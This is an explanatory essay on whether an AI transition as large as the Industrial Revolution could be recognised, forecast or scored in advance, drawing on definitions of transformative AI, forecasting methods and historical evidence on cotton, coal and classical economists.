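# Could an AI transition on the scale of the Industrial Revolution be recognized in advance?

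## The definition by impact and the objection to it

The standard definition of transformative AI is AI which "precipitates a transition comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution". Writers on the future of AI use the term in forecasts, such as a 10 percent chance of transformative AI by 2036, and in arguments about how governments and companies should prepare. Critics object that the term is useful for neither purpose, because people can recognize a transition of that size only long after it has started.

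### Where the definition comes from

Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, set out the definition for Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving. When choosing what to fund, the organization judged a cause's importance by how many people it would affect and how deeply, so Karnofsky defined the technology by its effects. This definition let him set aside debates about machine consciousness, and it could include a system that lacks most human abilities but is very good at, say, generating hypotheses and designing experiments.

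Karnofsky admitted that this wording leaves a lot to judgment, and he added a longer one under which AI is transformative if it meets any of three conditions:

- It could do, unaided, all the necessary work of human scientists in developing a technology that ultimately becomes "widely credited" as the main driver of such a transition.
- It could do, at roughly the cost of human workers, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs or more than half of the world's wages.
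- It is an AI-centered technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, advanced enough to be the main driver of the transition itself.

Only the condition about jobs does not mention the transition. The conditions about science and weapons both refer to the agricultural and industrial revolutions, and the one about science also depends on what is credited afterwards. Karnofsky noted that neither the longer nor the shorter definition strictly implies the other, though he thought that anything meeting the longer one would quite likely meet the shorter.

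Readers can easily underestimate how large a change the definition describes. Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, reported that most people who come across the definition misunderstand it, perhaps because talk of a "fourth industrial revolution" usually refers to something much smaller. To show the intended scale, he charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. On these measures, the change that followed the Industrial Revolution was much larger than anything around the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars.

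The verb "precipitates" also matters because a system can set off a transition long before the transition becomes visible. In a footnote to Muehlhauser's note, Open Philanthropy explained that it saw a decent chance that developments in AI would have more or less "locked in" the effects within a few decades, though it did not necessarily expect the effects themselves by then. It compared this to the Industrial Revolution, whose later impact may have been all but guaranteed by 1810. A forecast of transformative AI could therefore refer to the day someone builds the system, the point after which the outcome is hard to avoid, or the years in which the effects arrive, and these could be decades apart.

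Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) set a lower bar than Karnofsky in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*. They call AI "transformative" if its effects could resemble those of electricity, and keep "radically transformative" for change on the scale of the agricultural and industrial revolutions. They also define each level by the *potential* for impact, because they think nobody can say for certain in advance what a given type of system will bring about. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) still use Karnofsky's higher bar to define "transformative" AI in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review of the field for the research organization RAND.

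### Effects and abilities

Karnofsky's definition is based on what a technology does to the world, whereas a capability-based definition is based on what a system can do in a test. For example, *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. It scores ten abilities, including reasoning, working memory, mathematics and visual processing. Each contributes up to 10 percent to a total score, and 100 percent means AGI. The paper gives OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, a score of 27 percent and GPT-5, from 2025, a score of 57 percent, though both models are now well behind the leading ones. The advantage of a capability-based definition is that anyone with access to a system can work through the tasks and report a score without waiting to see what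 happens to the economy.

Hendrycks and colleagues state that their score does not directly predict automation or economic diffusion, meaning the spread of a technology into ordinary use across firms and households. Suppose a company builds a system that scores 100 percent and then keeps it in a vault. The system is AGI by their definition, but it is not transformative AI, because nothing outside the vault has changed. A system that scores 40 percent falls far short of AGI, but it would be transformative AI if it were so good at chemistry that it remade the world's industries.

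Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, when it is deployed in widely used products, and when it begins to have measurable effects on society. They point out that a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right.

Capability-based definitions have not produced agreement among the people who use them. Toner observed in 2026 that serious people had announced AGI's arrival several times since April 2025, while others still put it a decade or more away. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) checked the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks against five families of definition. The claim was supported only under definitions based on task performance. It could not be judged under definitions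 based on economic substitution, which require evidence that AI is replacing labor. This was one author's scoring, on evidence from 2024 and 2025, but it illustrates why testing a system alone cannot show whether it meets a definition that depends on economic effects.

Lawyers face the same difficulty with impact-based definitions. LawAI's *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, which reviews 101 definitions across 69 terms, credits impact-based terms with directing attention to the overall effects on society and allowing comparison with historical precedents. But it notes that people may be able to apply such terms only in retrospect, once AI has had time to spread through the economy. A regulator would like what the review calls "ex ante clarity", the ability to tell whether a given model falls under a definition, ideally before anyone deploys it.

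### The Industrial Revolution and how economists measure growth

The Industrial Revolution was the shift from hand production to mechanized manufacture in factories, powered increasingly by coal and steam. It began in Britain and is conventionally dated from about 1760 to 1840, though historians dispute how sharp a break it was. The agricultural revolution, thousands of years earlier, was the change from hunting and gathering to settled farming, and most of it took place before anyone kept written records. Most discussion of transformative AI therefore relies on the industrial case, for which there are at least some figures to debate. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone explain that historians single out the Industrial Revolution because they commonly regard it as the start of self-sustaining growth that has continued to the present, unlike earlier periods of prosperity.

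Economists usually measure that growth by output per head, the value of everything an economy produces in a year divided by its population. They adjust for changes in prices so that they can compare one year with another. Output per head shows roughly how much is available per person, but not how it is distributed.

A growth rate is the percentage by which such a quantity rises in a year. Each year's growth builds on the last, so small differences in the rate become large differences in the quantity. The number of years a quantity takes to double is roughly 70 divided by its growth rate, which gives 70 years at 1 percent and about 23 years at 3 percent. Over eighty years, the conventional length of the Industrial Revolution, an economy becomes a little more than twice as rich if its output per head grows by 1 percent a year, and more than ten times as rich at 3 percent. Actual growth varies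 from year to year with harvests, wars and financial panics. Trend growth, the underlying rate once these ups and downs are removed, is what matters for a lasting transition. Economists have to estimate it because they can't observe it directly.

Gross world product is the total output of all countries in a year, so it rises with population as well as with output per head. If output per head grows by 2 percent and population by 1 percent, gross world product grows by about 3 percent.

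Measured by economic growth, even the great transitions of the past look slow in any single year. According to The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve*, trend growth of output per head in the world's leading economy has never exceeded 3 percent a year. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone*, also put average annual growth during the Industrial Revolution below 3 percent, and say the "miracle" was that growth continued for decades. Forecasters, however, often translate transformative AI into a tenfold acceleration of economic growth, as Sarma and colleagues note. If gross world product now grows by about 3 percent a year, that means growth of 30 percent a year, which would double the world economy in under three years. A transition could be "comparable" to the Industrial Revolution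 in its eventual effect on human life without annual growth ever coming close to that rate.

### What it means to recognize a transition

"Recognize" can mean at least three things. Anticipation means having good reason to expect the transition before its effects appear. Detection means establishing from current data that the transition is under way. Retrospective dating means agreeing afterwards that it happened and when it began.

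An example of anticipation would be someone in Britain in 1750 arguing soundly, from the price of coal and the state of engineering, that manufacturing was about to change permanently. Detection would be someone in 1800 showing from the latest production figures that trend growth had risen. Retrospective dating would be a historian in 1900 persuading other historians that an industrial revolution had taken place and that it had started around 1760.

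Being able to predict an event does not guarantee being able to notice it as it happens or date it afterwards, and the reverse is also true. Seismologists cannot predict the day of an earthquake, but their instruments detect it almost at once and nobody disputes the date later. Physicists had good reason to expect the first atomic explosion, those present could not miss it, and its date is beyond dispute. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast the bomb with AGI largely for this reason. A shrewd observer might foresee a slow economic change that statisticians would still struggle to find in the data once it had begun.

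### The objection, step by step

The objection to the impact-based definition has four premises:

1. Whether AI counts as transformative depends on its effects on the world.
2. Effects as large as those of the Industrial Revolution take decades to show, and people take longer still to agree that they have happened and when they began.
3. Resolving a forecast means settling, by a rule fixed beforehand, whether the forecast event happened and when. That takes an outcome and a date on which people can agree.
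4. A warning must come while it is still possible to act on it.

The first premise is about the meaning of a term, which readers can check against Karnofsky's wording. The second is a historical and statistical claim about the time effects take to build up and what economists call a recognition lag. Here, that lag is the time between a change in trend growth and general agreement that it has happened. The third and fourth premises are about what forecasts and warnings are for.

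Two conclusions follow from these premises. The first is that if effects decide whether AI is transformative, and agreement about those effects takes decades, nobody can use the definition to resolve a forecast of transformative AI when it falls due. Karnofsky himself forecast in 2016 at least a 10 percent chance of transformative AI within twenty years. Suppose that a laboratory builds the decisive system in 2035, output per head begins to climb faster in the 2040s, economists accept in the 2060s that trend growth has risen, and historians agree by 2090 to date the transition from 2035. A judge deciding at the end of 2036 whether transformative AI had arrived would have almost no evidence, and it would take another half century to learn which forecasters had been worth listening to.

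The other conclusion, which relies on the fourth premise instead of the third, is that people can't get a warning by waiting for AI to meet the definition. In the same imagined history, a government that waited until then to prepare for lost jobs or new weapons would begin in the 2060s at the earliest, after much of the change had already happened. The claim that no warning is possible at all is much stronger. It requires the further premise that nothing people can observe before the effects gives them good reason to expect those effects, which is not among the four.

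A definition can make forecasts resolvable without providing any warning. Suppose everyone agrees that transformative AI arrives in the first year in which gross world product grows by 20 percent. A judge could then resolve a forecast from published statistics, but the transition would already be well under way by that year, and a government relying on the rule would have had no advance notice. Similarly, historians in 2090 could still usefully score a forecast made in 2016, but a warning issued in 2090 would be too late to help.

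Conversely, engineers might see a laboratory result that gives them excellent reason to expect an upheaval within ten years. Officials could act on that even if they never agreed on what would count as a transition comparable to the Industrial Revolution, or on the year it began. They would need anticipation, or detection early enough that most of the effects still lay ahead. A judge resolving a forecast needs detection or retrospective dating, and either can come late.

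## Whether a forecast of such a transition can be scored

Forecasters score a probability by comparing it with what happened. A common method, the Brier score, counts the outcome as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not, subtracts the stated probability, and squares the result. Lower scores are better. A 10 percent forecast that transformative AI will arrive by 2036 scores 0.01 if it hasn't arrived by then and 0.81 if it has. If two judges disagree about whether it has arrived, one would therefore rate the forecast nearly perfect and the other would rate it very bad.

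One score is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, because events with a 10 percent chance sometimes happen. Judges need many forecasts to check whether the events a forecaster rates at 10 percent happen about a tenth of the time, and this requires a steady supply of questions they can settle.

### What a scorable question needs

The psychologist Tetlock, whose team won a forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency, calls a question rigorous if judges can resolve it within a set time and with little room for debate (*Edge Master Class 2015*, 2015). Such a question passes the "clairvoyance test", meaning someone who could see the future perfectly could answer it without first asking what it meant.

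*Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) includes a more detailed checklist, written as instructions for an AI agent that screens tournament questions. The agent checks for ambiguous terms, unclear dates, inexact thresholds ("at least 50 percent" differs from "more than 50 percent") and technicalities that could make a question resolve contrary to its intent. The underlying test is whether ten people who looked at the question and the source would broadly agree on the outcome.

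The question "Will the World Bank report growth in gross world product of at least 6 percent for 2036?" is nearly precise enough to score. Its author would only need to specify which edition of the figures to use. "Will AI have precipitated a transition comparable to the Industrial Revolution by the end of 2036?" has a deadline, but people could easily disagree about the answer. Karnofsky did not expect them to agree. He offered his longer definition partly to help readers imagine how they might judge the matter "by their own judgment", which allows different readers to reach different answers.

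In *Defining and Unpacking Transformative AI* (2019), an early version of their paper on levels of transformation, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone compared four existing definitions of the term and found them too broad for forecasting. Some were circular. One referred to "radical changes in welfare, wealth or power", which leaves the reader to decide what counts as radical. Karnofsky's definition avoids that problem by naming a historical benchmark, but they thought it was still far from obvious what change would be "comparable to the industrial revolution". Other writers were using "transformative" for effects that AI was already having on businesses, so two people giving probabilities for "transformative AI" could mean quite different events.

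### Comparable in what respect

Anyone scoring such a forecast first has to decide what to compare. Muehlhauser's *How big a deal was the Industrial Revolution?* uses six measures: life expectancy, output per head, the share of people in extreme poverty, energy use per person, war-making capacity and the share of people living in a democracy. He also wanted to include happiness and the quality of social ties, but found no usable long-run figures for either.

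The choice of measure hardly matters for the Industrial Revolution, because all six measures eventually improved enormously. Muehlhauser estimated that average life expectancy worldwide may have varied by about five years throughout pre-industrial history, and that by 2000 it was about 36 years above its pre-industrial peak. The economist J. Bradford DeLong estimated that world output per person stayed between roughly $90 and $200 from ancient times to 1800 and reached $6,539 by 2000, in 1990 prices.

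With AI, the measures could diverge. Output and military power might multiply while life expectancy barely moved and democracy declined. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone distinguish three dimensions of change: how much of society it touches, how basic the affected parts of life are, and how large it is over a short period. Nuclear weapons changed war between great powers suddenly and fundamentally, but they affected much less of ordinary life than electricity did. An AI weapon might match the Industrial Revolution on some of these dimensions and fall far short on others, and there is no agreed way to weigh them against each other.

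### Vinding's test case

In 2021 Karnofsky published a series of essays about when someone would develop transformative AI. He put the chance at more than 10 percent by 2036, about 50 percent by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. The philosopher Magnus Vinding objected that the definitions behind these numbers were too vague for anyone to track the predictions. The essays mostly defined transformative AI as AI powerful enough to bring about a "new, qualitatively different future", and Vinding thought people could argue either way about whether many things qualified. Another definition required software with at least as profound an impact on the world's trajectory as the Industrial Revolution. Vinding asked how anyone would measure an impact on a trajectory, and he also tested the definition on a past period.

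By his figures, the world economy grew almost threefold between 1760 and 1840, and the United States began to emerge as a new power. Between 1940 and 2020, which he called the age of the computer, the economy grew about thirtyfold. The Soviet Union fell, China rose, and countries founded the United Nations and the European Union. One could argue that the computer age changed the world's course as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did, and that existing software brought about the change. If so, transformative AI in this sense arrived before most people began forecasting it.

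The threefold figure is probably too high. DeLong's estimates, which Vinding cites for the later period, rise 2.8-fold between 1750 and 1850. If growth was steady between the dates DeLong gives, the increase from 1760 to 1840 was nearer 2.3-fold. These early numbers are inexact because the estimates of world output per head that DeLong drew on begin only in 1820, as he explained in a note hosted by Equitable Growth, a research organization. A lower figure for the Industrial Revolution strengthens Vinding's contrast.

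Whether the comparison is fair depends on what one measures. The table uses DeLong's estimates, except for Vinding's thirtyfold figure and the World Bank's growth rate for 2000 to 2025.

| Growth of gross world product | Industrial Revolution | Computer age |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Total over the 80 years | about 2.3-fold | about thirtyfold |
| Average per year over the 80 years | 1.0% | 4.3% |
| Average per year beforehand | 0.5% (1700–1750) | 2.5% (1900–1940) |
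| Average per year later | 2.3% (1850–1900) | 3.4% (2000–2025) |

Total growth is a poor test of a transition. It is far higher for the computer age than for the Industrial Revolution, but an economy already growing at 2.5 percent a year will expand about sevenfold in eighty years without any transition. The average growth rate is a poor test too, because a high rate may have carried over from the period before.

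The change in the growth rate is a better comparison because it shows what was new. The Industrial Revolution stands out clearly on this measure. World growth more than quadrupled between the early eighteenth century and the late nineteenth, whereas growth in this century is only about a third faster than between 1900 and 1940, a period that included two wars and the Depression.

Even this comparison depends on how the judge measures the increase and which years they include. The average rate for 1940 to 2020 was 1.8 percentage points above the rate beforehand, compared with half a point for 1760 to 1840. The Industrial Revolution shows the larger increase only if the judge measures it as a multiple of the earlier rate or includes the decades after the period's conventional end. There are good reasons for doing both, but the rule would have to specify them before the forecast fell due.

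Vinding also considered a version of the definition that does specify a number, a tenfold acceleration in world growth. He thought it left out much of what worries people about AI. If the world economy grew by only 1 percent a year for another 150 years, it would end up about four and a half times as large without growth ever accelerating. AI could still have permanently changed the values that govern society by then, but under this definition that change would not count as transformative.

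### How much of the change AI must have caused

Vinding's test case also depends on the word "precipitated". He wrote that the economy could not have grown as it did without software, but that software was one factor among several. His figures show the world economy more than tripling between 1940 and 1965, when very few firms had a computer. Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, noted in 2020 that computers had no noticeable effect on productivity growth until the 1990s. A judge would probably reject Vinding's case if "precipitated" means that software was the main cause, but might accept it if the word means only that software was indispensable.

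The usual way to measure a cause is to ask what would have happened without it, but this works badly when several causes are each necessary. If a boom needs both better software and cheap electricity, removing either one prevents it, so by this test each is responsible for the whole boom. Vinding raised a related puzzle about the growth rule. If growth accelerated tenfold while software's share of the economy stayed the same, it would be unclear whether software had caused the acceleration.

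Karnofsky's condition about AI scientists handles the problem by requiring that people "widely" credit the technology those scientists develop as the main driver. That standard excludes a technology that was only one necessary factor. But the outcome then depends on what people come to believe, the condition gives no date for judging it, and historians may never agree.

Researchers have not agreed on cause and effect in the Industrial Revolution. Muehlhauser assumed for convenience that it was the primary cause of the gains he charted, but warned that this was "quite plausibly wrong" and hard to prove. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone found no consensus that any single technology, even the steam engine, had ever caused change on that scale alone. Clusters of technologies seem to have done so, perhaps together with other social factors. They added that AI may be more like a cluster than a single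 invention, which would make it easier to credit such a change to "AI" as a whole but harder to credit it to any particular system.

Garfinkel suggested a more tractable question, asking whether an economist in 2100 would say that AI had contributed at least as much to American productivity growth between 2010 and 2100 as electricity did between 1900 and 1940, in each case compared with a world without the technology. Garfinkel put the chance of a yes at between 50 and 75 percent. The question specifies a country, a quantity, a benchmark and a judge, so it is far closer to a scorable forecast. But it concerns a smaller change than the Industrial Revolution, and Garfinkel acknowledged that because AI runs on electricity, the two contributions are hard to separate.

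### Which year counts as the arrival

Even if judges agreed that AI had caused a comparable transition, they might date it differently. The Industrial Revolution can be dated to its conventional start around 1760, to its possible lock-in by 1810, or to the period between about 1800 and 1880, when Muehlhauser finds that many worldwide measures of well-being turned upward. The upturn came later in countries such as China and India.

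If a forecaster in 1750 had given a 90 percent chance that such a transition would arrive by 1800, two judges who agreed on every fact about the period could score the forecast very differently. A judge who dates the transition from the first factories and engines of the 1760s would score it at 0.01, which is excellent. A judge who dates it from when the outcome was locked in, or from when the worldwide measures changed course, would score it at 0.81.

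Karnofsky's 2021 forecasts were about the year someone *develops* transformative AI. A laboratory can record the day it finishes a system, but no one can identify that day as the arrival date until the system's effects are known. If the transition comes from a long series of models, each somewhat better than the last, there may be no single completion date to pick.

When asked how likely it was that AI progress this century would be as transformative as the Industrial Revolution, Garfinkel said he was wary of the concept as a forecasting target. Even with a video recording of the future of AI, he said, he might have a lot of trouble labeling the decade in which such progress had been achieved.

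He gave reasons why the recording might not help. The Industrial Revolution stood out because several important trends, above all output per head, turned unusually sharply. If growth accelerates radically again, people could apply the label to the period when the change becomes clear. But growth might never rise that much. The trend to watch might then be the share of people who work for pay, since it could eventually fall to nearly zero, but the decline could be very gradual and have no clear turning point.

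The video is in effect a clairvoyance test, and the concept fails it. Garfinkel's viewer knows everything that will happen and still can't name the decade, because there may be no moment that deserves the label more than its neighbors. The usual remedy for vague wording is a better definition, such as the first year in which fewer than a fifth of adults have paid work. The viewer could then read the year off the recording, but a threshold of a tenth or a third would be just as reasonable and might give a date decades away.

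The thought experiment has limits. Garfinkel said only that he might have this trouble, and the viewer would have none if the transition were sudden. Some questions can also be answered even when the boundary is blurred. People can agree that a man had a full head of hair at 20 and was bald at 70 without agreeing on the year he went bald. In the same way, a viewer might be sure that the world had been transformed by 2100 but not by 2020. It might therefore be possible to score Karnofsky's forecast for 2100 even if his forecast for 2036 fell in the disputed years.

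### Whether a vague concept can guide priorities

In reply to Vinding, Karnofsky agreed that the concept was quite vague and said it was "not the kind of thing I think we could just hand to superforecasters", the unusually accurate forecasters identified by Tetlock's tournaments. But he thought it referred to something important and had not seen a better way to describe it. He believed most people could get a pretty good idea of what he meant, and he did not know of anyone who had implied the term was precise.

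Karnofsky also thought his essays described a specific technology clearly enough: AI that could automate essentially all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology. Vinding had also objected that this description gave no minimum size for the speed-up, and that scientists of the past might say machines already do most of what they called science. He added that going from 90 to 99 percent automation could take years, at familiar rates of growth. Karnofsky answered that enough automation would produce dramatically faster progress than ever before, because faster science leads to still faster science. He believed this but did not consider it self-evident or tightly proven.

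Vinding did not accept that most readers understood the term, and the evidence favors him. Open Philanthropy itself reported in 2019 that most people who came across its definition misunderstood it. Vinding also asked why the concept was suitable for a series devoted to forecasting one number, the year of its arrival, if it was unsuitable for clearly resolvable forecasts. He thought Karnofsky should at least have stated the limitation at the outset, alongside figures such as "more than a 10% chance".

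Tetlock's work suggests that forecasters commonly face a trade-off between rigor and relevance. Policymakers care about the stability of the eurozone or the intentions of China, while the questions that judges can settle cleanly tend to be about small things such as Spanish bond yields. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) find the same trade-off in forecasting threats to humanity's survival. They recommend asking a mix of questions, some easy to resolve but only loosely relevant and others plainly relevant but hard to resolve, and they propose ways of scoring the second kind indirectly. In their view, a question that can't be scored can still be useful for setting priorities, as long as people ask other kinds too.

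A rough concept is enough for some decisions. When choosing what to fund, Karnofsky asked whether a development in a field could compare with the most significant developments in history, and he thought the answer was usually no. The differences in scale are so large that a funder can use this question to separate AI from most other causes without naming a year or a growth rate. Muehlhauser judged that even a universal cure for cancer would probably matter vastly less than AI able to automate most human labor. Disputes over exactly what counts as "comparable" would not change that ranking.

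Using a probability or a date requires a more precise definition of the transition. Karnofsky estimated at least a 10 percent chance of it within twenty years. He wrote that he would probably have kept AI as a focus area without this estimate, but that it was important to ranking AI as highly as he did. Anyone challenging that ranking would need to know what the 10 percent referred to. A funder deciding whether to spend its money this decade or later would also need to know what "arrival" means. If it means the point at which the outcome is locked in, money spent afterwards may achieve very little. If it means the years in which most of the effects appear, the best time to spend could be decades earlier.

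## What people living through the Industrial Revolution noticed

Critics of the impact-based definition say that people recognized the Industrial Revolution only decades after it began. How true this is depends on which aspect of it they mean. Someone living in Britain between 1760 and 1840 could have recognized that new machines and industries were appearing, that the whole economy was growing faster, or that this growth would last. They could see the machines by visiting a mill, but detecting faster growth required national figures covering many years. Past records alone could not establish that the growth would continue.

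### New machines and industries

People in the cotton trade almost certainly noticed the spinning machines. In the early 1700s, spinning 100 pounds of raw cotton into yarn took more than 50,000 hours of labor. According to figures quoted in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson 2024), the same job took 2,000 hours with the spinning "mule" that Samuel Crompton introduced in 1780, and 300 hours with the power-assisted mules of about 1795.

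Workers rioted against spinning machines in 1779, about fifteen years after James Hargreaves invented the spinning jenny. Around the same time, cotton spinners complained to Parliament that poor people owned the jennies, which were small enough to use at home, while the rich owned the factory machines. The riots then stopped because cheap yarn created enough weaving work to employ the spinners who had lost their jobs.

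Educated people were discussing the cotton mills in print within a few years. *The Origins of the Idea of the Industrial Revolution* (Hardy, 2016) quotes the journalist William Combe, who wrote in 1789 that Richard Arkwright's spinning machine, then only about twenty years old, had "portended a considerable revolution in the manufactures of Great Britain". In 1812 the poet Robert Southey described a "tremendous change" in English society over the previous forty years, mostly for the worse, and named better machinery as a chief cause. That would date the change from about 1772, close to the date historians now use.

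David Ricardo, a founder of modern economics, changed his mind about whether machinery could reduce the demand for labor. In 1817 he rejected the writer John Barton's argument that it could, and in 1819 he told the House of Commons that it did not. In 1821 he added a chapter to his *Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* saying that his opinion had undergone "a considerable change". He wrote in a letter that if machinery could do all the work that labor did, there would be no demand for labor.

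Acemoglu and Johnson think the weavers' troubles probably changed Ricardo's mind about machinery. Factories had about 2,400 power looms in 1813 and 14,150 in 1820. Hand-loom weavers' average earnings fell from 240 pence a week in 1806 to 99 in 1820. As a member of a parliamentary committee on poor relief, Ricardo would have heard a lot about workers who could not earn a living. No document records what changed his mind, and some economists think that in his new chapter he still expected machinery to raise the demand for labor in the long run. But he was plainly paying attention to machines and their effects while factory owners were still installing them.

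People therefore recognized the new machines within about twenty years, well before anyone gave the Industrial Revolution its name.

### Growth of the whole economy

It was much harder to know whether the economy as a whole was growing faster. Nobody published regular figures for total output, and before the first census in 1801 nobody had a reliable count of the population, which is needed to work out output per head. *Reconstructing the Industrial Revolution* (Riello and O'Brien, 2004) reports that a significant minority of educated people believed the population was stagnant or even falling.

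The best statistics available were for foreign trade, and they made cotton look more important to the economy than it was. Cotton goods rose from 6 percent of British exports by value in the mid-1780s to 42 percent by 1814–16. Their share of the whole economy rose from about 1 percent in the early 1780s to only 7 or 8 percent in 1811–13. Early on, even doubling cotton output over ten years would have added only about 1 percent to total output, or about a tenth of a percentage point to annual growth.

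War made the trend harder to judge. Britain fought France for most of the period from 1793 to 1815, and when trade slumped after the peace, people feared that British manufacturing had succeeded only because of wartime conditions. Hardy finds that the recovery of the early 1820s changed their view. In 1822 the prime minister, Lord Liverpool, said that anyone who had left Britain before 1792 and now returned would find "the whole face of the country entirely altered". Two years later William Huskisson, the minister responsible for trade, told the Commons that he knew of nothing in the history of commerce to compare with the rise in cotton exports since 1780.

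These speeches came some sixty years after the conventional start of the Industrial Revolution, but before its conventional end. In Hardy's view, the belief that cotton and steam had transformed Britain became an orthodoxy over the following years. Riello and O'Brien, more skeptical, conclude that few Britons, even well-informed ones, thought they were living through a revolution important to the history of civilization. Much of the south of England, where the ruling class spent most of its time, looked as it always had. Writers such as Jane Austen, William Wordsworth and Edmund Burke seem not to have realized that they were living through a transition to a modern world.

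The two accounts are partly about different people. Hardy relies on ministers and writers on trade, whose job was to follow manufacturing. They were praising a national success, which is a smaller claim than announcing a new stage of civilization. Their evidence was also selective. Huskisson knew how much cotton Britain exported, but he could not have worked out from this how fast total output was growing, a rate economic historians still dispute.

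A family that measured the economy by what its earnings could buy, however, had little reason in the early decades to think that growth had sped up. Acemoglu and Johnson judge that average wages, adjusted for prices, were largely flat from the end of the eighteenth century to 1820 and probably did not start to rise until some time in the 1830s.

Foreign visitors could compare Britain with their own countries. Riello and O'Brien examined about ninety diaries and travel books, mostly from 1815 to 1851, and found many vivid descriptions of steam engines, factory chimneys and railways. Eighteenth-century travelers had written about similar things without any clear sense that Britain was exceptional. But even the later visitors seldom tried to explain what they saw. The French economist Michel Chevalier complained that they marveled at the ships, the gaslights and the height of the chimneys but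 never asked how England had come to have them.

### Why the economists ruled out lasting growth

Adam Smith, Thomas Malthus and David Ricardo, the leading classical economists, asked what made a country rich. They knew that England had advanced substantially over the previous two centuries, and they attributed much of this to specialization and larger markets. But they concluded that growth must eventually stop. The historian E. A. Wrigley explains their reasons in an article for VoxEU.

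In their theory, production needs land, labor and capital. Population can grow and people can save, so labor and capital can increase more or less indefinitely, but a country has only so much land. Land supplied food and nearly every raw material of the time, including wool, leather and timber. Even metals depended on it, because ironmasters smelted ore with charcoal made from wood.

To produce more, people therefore had to farm worse land or work existing land harder, and either way each additional worker would add less than the one before. Suppose that ten workers on a country's best land grow 100 sacks of grain. Ten more on poorer land add 80, and another ten on even poorer land add 60. Total output has risen from 100 sacks to 240, but output per worker has fallen from ten sacks to eight. As returns fall, so do wages and profits, until nobody has much reason to invest and growth ends.

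Better tools and methods could postpone this, but the economists thought these would also bring diminishing gains. Malthus argued that population would eventually outgrow any increase in resources. Smith expected that a country which had become as rich as its soil, climate and position allowed would probably have very low wages and profits. Ricardo thought the laws of nature would make this condition permanent.

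They had good historical grounds for believing it. As the anthropologist Alan Macfarlane explains in *E.A. Wrigley and the Riddle of the World*, a survey of Wrigley's work, several great civilizations had grown rich for a time and then stalled or declined. The most recent example was Holland, the wealthiest country in Europe at the end of the seventeenth century. Wrigley thought that until almost the middle of the nineteenth century, it was reasonable to fear the same would happen to England. John Stuart Mill, the leading British economist of the next generation, still held that the limit applied to manufacturing as well as farming, because manufacturers got their materials from the land.

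Ricardo changed his mind about machinery but continued to believe that the economy would stop growing. A machine that spins more yarn per hour still needs fiber, and the people who tend it still need food and fuel. He could therefore accept that machines were transforming the cotton trade, and even harming its workers, without giving up that belief.

### Coal and the limit of land

The limit that the economists described was already weakening as they wrote. Wrigley restates that limit in terms of energy. Plants capture less than half a percent of the sunlight that reaches them, and almost all the energy people used came from a year's plant growth, as food for workers, fodder for animals or wood for fires. Coal also comes from plants, but it holds millions of years of growth, so a country that burns it can use far more energy in a year than its fields and forests produce.

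The table gives Wrigley's estimates for England and Wales, as published by VoxEU, in terajoules (trillions of joules) a year. The total includes the two fuels, human and animal labor, wind, and water.

| Decade | Coal | Firewood | All sources | Coal's share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1561–70 | 6,930 | 21,490 | 65,130 | 11% |
| 1700–9 | 84,000 | 22,480 | 168,940 | 50% |
| 1750–9 | 140,810 | 22,560 | 230,850 | 61% |
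| 1800–9 | 408,680 | 18,540 | 517,080 | 79% |
| 1850–9 | 1,689,100 | 2,240 | 1,835,300 | 92% |

When Smith published *The Wealth of Nations* in 1776, coal supplied well over half of the country's energy. By the time Ricardo called the limit permanent, in 1817, it supplied about four-fifths. In the 1850s it provided roughly 75 times as much energy each year as firewood had at the start of the eighteenth century. Wrigley calculates that smelting iron with charcoal on a mid-nineteenth-century scale would have required covering all of Britain with trees.

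For a long time coal was useful only for heat. People burned it at home and used it to boil salt water and warm dye vats, but ironmasters needed decades of trial and error to smelt with it because its impurities spoiled the metal. Work that required motion still depended mostly on muscle. The steam engine turned heat into motion, so coal could pump water out of mines, drive spinning machines and eventually pull trains.

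Wrigley argues that lasting economic growth required a source of energy other than each year's plant growth, but this does not mean that such a source was enough. Coal eased only part of the limit set by plant growth, because it could not provide food or fiber for cloth. Britain also relied on other countries' land. It imported raw cotton, increasingly from slave plantations in the United States, and changed in this period from an exporter of grain to an importer.

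Historians compiled Wrigley's table long after 1800, once scholars in several European countries had agreed on how to measure food, fodder, wood, wind, water and coal in the same unit. But the coal trade was visible much earlier. By the end of the seventeenth century, about half the tonnage of the English merchant fleet was carrying coal down the east coast.

Even the complete figures would not have shown a clear turning point. Growth in total coal use rose from about 1 percent a year in the first half of the eighteenth century to 2 percent in the second half and 3 percent in the first half of the nineteenth. But Wrigley finds that coal use per person had been doubling roughly every fifty years since the sixteenth century, so a statistician who plotted it in 1800 would have seen a long, steady rise.

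Wrigley credits the generation of Karl Marx, born in 1818, with fully appreciating what had happened. They saw that output was rising quickly and thought it reasonable to expect the rise to continue, though they disagreed about where it would lead.

### How the Industrial Revolution got its name

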